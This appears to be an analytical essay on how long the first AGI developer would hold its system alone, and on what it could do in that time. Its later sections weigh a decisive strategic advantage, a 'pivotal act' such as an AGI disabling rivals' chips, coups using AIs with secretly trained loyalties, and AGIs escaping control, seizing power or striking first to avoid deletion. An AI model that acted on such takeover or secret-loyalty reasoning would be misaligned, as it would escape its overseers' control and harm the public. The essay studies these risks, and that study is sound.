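| AI Futures Project | 1 month | Two American rivals match the leader |
| AI Futures Project | Over 6 months | China's best company matches the leader |

Both scenarios' figures are for the gap before AGI arrives. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, assumed a gap for late 2025 that now looks too wide, since OpenAI matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 23 days that December. The AI Futures Project's later scenario assumes a gap of only a month at the start of 2027, because several companies were competing for the lead when the author wrote it. The shorter gap fits the recent record better, but the author chose it to explore a close race and didn't present it as a forecast.

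In both scenarios, an outside copy also appears much earlier than the lead over China would suggest. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 is stolen only a month after it first appears in the story, long before a Chinese company could have built it. The lead over China is therefore about six months, but the model runs exclusively on its developer's compute for only about a month.

Estimates of the American lead over China are longer, but they usually don't affect the exclusive period. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the best American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible if the United States acts now to close loopholes in its export controls and stop large-scale distillation. It argues that Chinese developers have the talent but not the chips. A developer with more chips can run more experiments, find better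 algorithms, and increasingly have AI do the research. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with the Chinese companies and has long campaigned for these controls, but Chinese executives have also complained about the shortage of chips.

A two-year lead over China would not lengthen the exclusive period if another American company were only four months behind. The lead would matter if the US government combined its leading companies into one project. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, two of the three leading American companies merge, and the president then makes the third sell them most of its compute. The nearest large rival would then be Chinese. If that rival were 24 months behind, the exclusive period would last about 13 months on average under the earlier assumptions, and less if China's intelligence agencies made stealing the AGI their top priority.

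*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American leads don't last. It reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. But score gaps don't measure how far behind one country is in time. When both countries' models get nearly every question right, their scores are almost the same, even if one country reached that score a year earlier. Chinese models have lagged by an average of about seven months since 2023.

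RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses simulations to examine when an early lead in AGI becomes permanent. In some, technology spreads, the leader can't expand quickly enough, and the rival catches up. In the others, even a modest early lead grows until the rival can hardly compete. The lead can grow this way without AI improving itself, because a leader with more customers learns more from them and can spend the profits on more data centres.

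RAND gives no duration in months and asks about a different end point. A leader could face competition from a second operator after four months and still dominate the economy ten years later. RAND's result is more relevant to the majority end point, since the leader's profits would pay for the chips it needs. A developer that kept its AGI entirely in-house would give up both the customers and the profits.

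Forecasters don't expect one company to dominate for long. On a related question listed on Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, they gave a 5% chance that an AI company would dominate the economy five years after AGI. Fewer than 100 people had answered it, and a company could run most of the world's AGIs without coming close to dominating the economy. The forecasters gave Alphabet a 33% chance of building the first AGI, Anthropic 26% and OpenAI 22%. Such an even split doesn't show how long the lag would be, but it suggests that most of these people didn't think any one company was already far ahead.

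## What the developer could do with the time

Byrnes thought the length of the exclusive period would matter only if the developer did something during it that changed what happened afterwards. He considered this unlikely. He expected the developer to have its AGIs beat benchmarks, do scientific research and make money, and to hold many serious meetings with government officials.

### Why Byrnes expects no lasting effect

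His main reason is that the developer couldn't make the world able to withstand later AGIs that nobody controls, even with millions of obedient AGIs to help. His essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) discusses the practical difficulties. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Once many groups can run AGIs, one of them will sooner or later lose control of one.
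2. An uncontrolled AGI could do enormous damage, and causing damage is easier than preventing it.
3. People with obedient AGIs would mostly keep to the law and check what their AGIs did, which would slow them down. The uncontrolled AGI would have no such limits.
4. The defenders therefore couldn't protect the world in advance without doing things that most people would find unacceptable.

The risk of losing control of an AGI is greater once careless groups can run one, which might happen when somebody releases an open-weight equivalent. The second operator will probably be another large company with its own safety staff, and open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so defenders might have somewhat longer than the exclusive period. But they couldn't rely on this, because the models that broke into other organisations' computers this year belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both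 have safety teams.

The claim that attack is easier than defence is most convincing for biology. One laboratory could release an engineered disease, while protecting everyone might take vaccines or filtered air for billions of people. Attackers have less of an advantage in software, because a company can write one fix for all its users. Early attackers may also be weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post, points out that an AI expecting its developer to delete it might gamble on a small chance of success, and that another might overestimate its strength. Such attacks would at least serve as a warning if they failed.

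The limits on what defenders may do are the hardest part of the argument to answer. Within a week, a million AGIs could write fixes for all the flaws they found in hospital software, but each hospital would still have to test and install them, and more AGIs wouldn't speed that up much. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that institutions in general can't deliberate as fast as AI-driven change would require, so the preparation has to happen beforehand.

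Byrnes is probably right that a few months wouldn't be enough to make the world safe from later AGIs, but his own figures suggest that the developer could do other things with a lasting effect. He expects at most 30 person-years of research between the first impressive results and superintelligence. A thousand AGIs working at human speed could do that much in 11 days. The work might not divide so neatly among them, but the developer could well have a superintelligence before any rival had an AGI.

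### How many AGIs one developer would have

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an estimate in 2022 that suggests a single developer could have an enormous workforce. He calculated that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He assumed that training takes 1e30 FLOP and that each copy needs 1e14 FLOP per second:

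1e30 FLOP ÷ 1e14 FLOP per second = 1e16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

Karnofsky took his assumptions from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and he had the year 2036 in mind. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training is about ten times its central estimate of the compute available in 2036.

No developer is close to having this much compute. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would have needed about nine years at peak speed to perform 1e30 operations. To run 317 million copies at once, a developer would need 16 million H100e, equal to all the AI compute operating worldwide at the time. The table shows what OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e could have done, assuming AGIs work around the clock and humans work 2,000 hours a year.

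| Compute per AGI (FLOP per second) | AGIs running at once | Human working years done in four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1e14 (Byrnes and Karnofsky) | 34 million | 50 million |
| 1e15 (Carlsmith) | 3.4 million | 5 million |
| 2.96e18 (the highest estimate) | 1,200 | 1,700 |

Karnofsky thought that hundreds of millions of AIs working together could defeat humanity even if none was smarter than a person. His 317 million would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, and OpenAI's 34 million would equal less than 1%. The 3.4 million in the middle row would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves. By the highest estimate, the developer would have only as many AIs as a medium-sized company has staff, and it would struggle to do anything that other companies couldn't.

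### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. According to a blog post summarising chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, a lead of months over everyone else might be enough, but that means a lead in strong superintelligence, which is far beyond AGI.

Bostrom's reasoning depends on how long AI takes to get from roughly human level to superintelligence, which he calls the takeoff. If it takes days or weeks, a developer a few months ahead will finish before its nearest rival starts. If it takes decades, many developers will go through it at the same time. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the book, reports that Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff likely, though its author didn't find his argument convincing.

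Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to show that even a gradual takeoff might be enough. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead worth 30 years takes much less time to build up:

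30 years ÷ 100 = 0.3 years, or about 3.6 months

30 years ÷ 10 = 3 years, or 36 months

If a rival were two to eight months behind, the developer could have a decisive strategic advantage if progress were 100 times faster, but not if it were ten times faster. Kokotajlo put the chance of one project gaining the ability to take over at 30% or more. He later called one of the key arguments in his post "importantly flawed" and advised against including the post in a collection of the year's best work (*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*).

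The calculation is still useful because it shows that the developer must keep the faster progress to itself. If the rival's research speeds up at the same time, perhaps because both companies use similar AIs, a lead that was four months at the old speed is still worth only four months of progress at that speed. If only the developer's research speeds up a hundredfold, four months are worth 33 years of progress at the old speed. Having the only AGI makes the second case more likely, but a hundredfold increase would also need factories and laboratories that could keep up with the AGIs' designs, and the developer doesn't own these.

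Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted that a small project could get so far ahead. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another post from the reading group, he said that even a 10,000-fold increase in productivity would leave a project with a $1 billion budget with a modest fraction of the world's output. He also thought others were more likely to seize a very productive company's assets than to let it seize theirs. He thought the main exception would be a rapid jump in ability that took nearly everyone by surprise.

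Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $70 billion a year, so they would need to grow only 143-fold to reach the same $10 trillion. That would still take nearly two years at the rate its revenue grew between the first and third quarters. Christiano's objection is weaker than it was in 2014, but it is still good evidence against economic dominance within a few months.

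The history of the atomic bomb also suggests that sole possession of a powerful technology isn't always enough to keep rivals from getting it. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. One commenter thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities early. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from far greater losses in 1941 and 1942, so a few bombs wouldn't have crippled it. KatjaGrace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group would have found domination much harder.

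In *The free world must prevail*, from Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, comparable only with nuclear weapons. Even if he is right, a developer with AGI would have to build superintelligence and then turn its ideas into weapons before a rival did the same.

### A pivotal act

A pivotal act is a single action that permanently changes the situation, usually by preventing anyone else from building an AGI that could destroy humanity. The term comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. His best-known example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, which he uses to illustrate the scale required, not as a plan. Kokotajlo suggested a milder act, in which a developer with a decisive advantage helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

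Byrnes made an exception for pivotal acts, because a successful one would plainly change what followed. But destroying chips once wouldn't be enough. Suppose a developer with OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 disabled the other 14.3 million H100e in the world. If factories kept producing chips at the rate needed to triple the original stock in a year, they would replace the losses in about seven months. The developer would also have to control chip production, or persuade governments to, for as long as the danger lasted.

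Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that a company does harm merely by planning to shut down everyone else's AI projects by force. The plan gives other developers a reason to fear the company and work faster, and it gives foreign governments a reason to steal the AGI or attack the data centres where it runs. He preferred that many institutions bring about the same result together.

This criticism seems right for any plan that others are likely to discover, and a company with thousands of employees would have trouble keeping such a plan secret. Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that cooperation may fail, and that a pivotal act might then be the only option left. But the developer would probably have only a few months to make sure both that its AGI was obedient and that the act would work.

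According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has since proposed a collective alternative, which is to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research. A developer could use the months before its AGI runs elsewhere to help negotiate a similar delay, by showing governments what the system can do and designing ways to check compliance. This would take little compute, but governments rarely reach such important agreements within six months.

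### Seizing power

A group that wanted power for itself might use many of the same methods as one trying to make the world safe. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) examines how a few people, such as a company's executives or a head of state, could use advanced AI to take over a country. A coup normally depends on soldiers, officials and technicians, who can stop it if enough of them refuse to cooperate, but AIs doing their work might not refuse.

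Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. The leaders of a government or company might replace its staff with AIs that are openly loyal to them. Somebody might secretly train AIs to serve one person, and other organisations might then adopt them without knowing. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

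Only sole access depends directly on the exclusive period, and it would become much less useful once a rival had an equivalent AGI that could help the developer's opponents. A secret loyalty could last far longer. If the developer built one into its AGI and the armed forces adopted the system, a rival catching up wouldn't remove the loyalty.

Getting AGIs into the armed forces would take time, however, and would probably end the exclusive period, because a classified network with no outside connection needs its own copy of the weights, like the one OpenAI supplied for Venado. The group could avoid this by working entirely from the developer's data centres, but then it couldn't rely on AGIs to replace soldiers. It would need human allies or many machines it could control remotely.

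The cloud companies that own the data centres, or the government, could also interfere by cutting the power. A head of state who already controlled the army and the police would have less to fear from this than a company's executives, so in a short period a coup from inside government is more plausible than one by the executives.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would also be in danger from their own AIs. They would have to trust the AIs to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to keep the AIs under control at the same time, so an AGI with aims of its own could take power for itself. This is a good reason for a cautious group not to attempt a coup, though the people most tempted by one may not be very cautious.

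### A defensive head start

The developer could also use its AGI to find and fix security flaws before others exploit them, as Anthropic tried to do on a small scale with Mythos Preview. This wouldn't require a majority of the world's compute. Even the 1,200 AGIs of the highest estimate could be useful, since Mythos found thousands of flaws without being an AGI.

Installing the repairs would take much longer than finding the flaws. Suppose AGIs write a repair for every serious flaw in the first week, and owners then fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. A quarter would still be vulnerable after four months, and about 6% after eight. That would greatly help banks and their customers, because criminals would have fewer targets, but it might not help much against an AGI that needed only one way into a power grid.

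This use therefore passes Byrnes's test in a limited way. It could make some attacks fail and slow others down, but it wouldn't make the world safe from every later AGI. The most useful preparation would be work that takes AGIs weeks and people years, such as rewriting old software or designing tests for new diseases, though factories would still have to make the tests.

A defensive programme wouldn't end the exclusive period as long as outsiders used the AGI on the developer's own chips. But some of the organisations most in need of protection, such as military laboratories, might insist on a local copy, which would end it. The developer would also have to explain where so many repairs came from, and its rivals would soon guess that it had an AGI.

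### Waiting to make the AGI safer

The developer could wait before using its AGI more widely, and spend the time making it safer. Bostrom recently argued for something like this in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which recommends in many cases getting to AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, his reason for pausing is that he expects safety researchers to make unusually fast progress once they have a real AGI to study, then slow down as they run out of easy improvements. Mindplex puts the pause at perhaps weeks to months.

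In the paper's simplest model of timing, launching earlier raises the chance that the AI kills everyone, while launching later means that more people die of ordinary causes before the AI can help them. The table gives some of the waits that maximise the life expectancy of people alive today.

| How much safety work cuts the risk each year | Initial risk of 5% | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% |
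|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months |

The waits are short enough to fit into a fairly long exclusive period if the initial risk is 5%, but most are too long if it is 20%, even if safety research goes very well. Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive, and giving weight to future generations would probably favour longer waits. His model also doesn't cover what a developer should do if a less careful rival is about to launch.

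The main difficulty is competition. A developer that waits eight months while a competitor builds its own AGI in four hasn't reduced the risk from the competitor's system. The developer could share its safety methods, which might be the most valuable use of the time, but competitors would have to trust them and be willing to use them. Aschenbrenner, who also fears a tight race, writes that "every month of lead will matter for safety".

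### What fits into a few months

The times in this table are rough judgments based on the arguments above. They assume that each AGI needs little enough compute for the developer to run at least a few million.

| Use of the period | Time needed | More compute than the developer controls? | Would the attempt end the exclusive period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | About 4 months if progress is 100 times faster, 3 years if 10 times | Perhaps not for research, but it also needs factories | Not directly, though expanding to more sites raises the risk of theft |
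| Pivotal act | Perhaps weeks to disable chips, then years of enforcement | Probably not for the first step | Success would prolong it, but failure might lead a government to seize the AGI |
| Seizing power in one country | Perhaps months from inside government, probably longer for a company | Probably not | Yes, if the armed forces need their own copies |
| Repairing software | Months for the most important systems, years for the rest | No | Only if outsiders host the AGI |
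| Safety work before wider use | Months if the initial risk is low, often years if it is high | No | No |

A developer with a close rival would probably have two to eight months. In that time it could finish part of the software repairs and some of the safety work. A pivotal act or a seizure of power might also be possible, but only if the developer or the plotters had prepared before the AGI existed. They would have no time to recover from a serious mistake.

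A two-year lead would make most of these uses easier, but by less than its length suggests, because the weights would probably leak before the rival finished its own AGI. A thief with a few dozen chips couldn't undo two years of software repairs, but a government with a stolen AGI could do a lot to resist a takeover.
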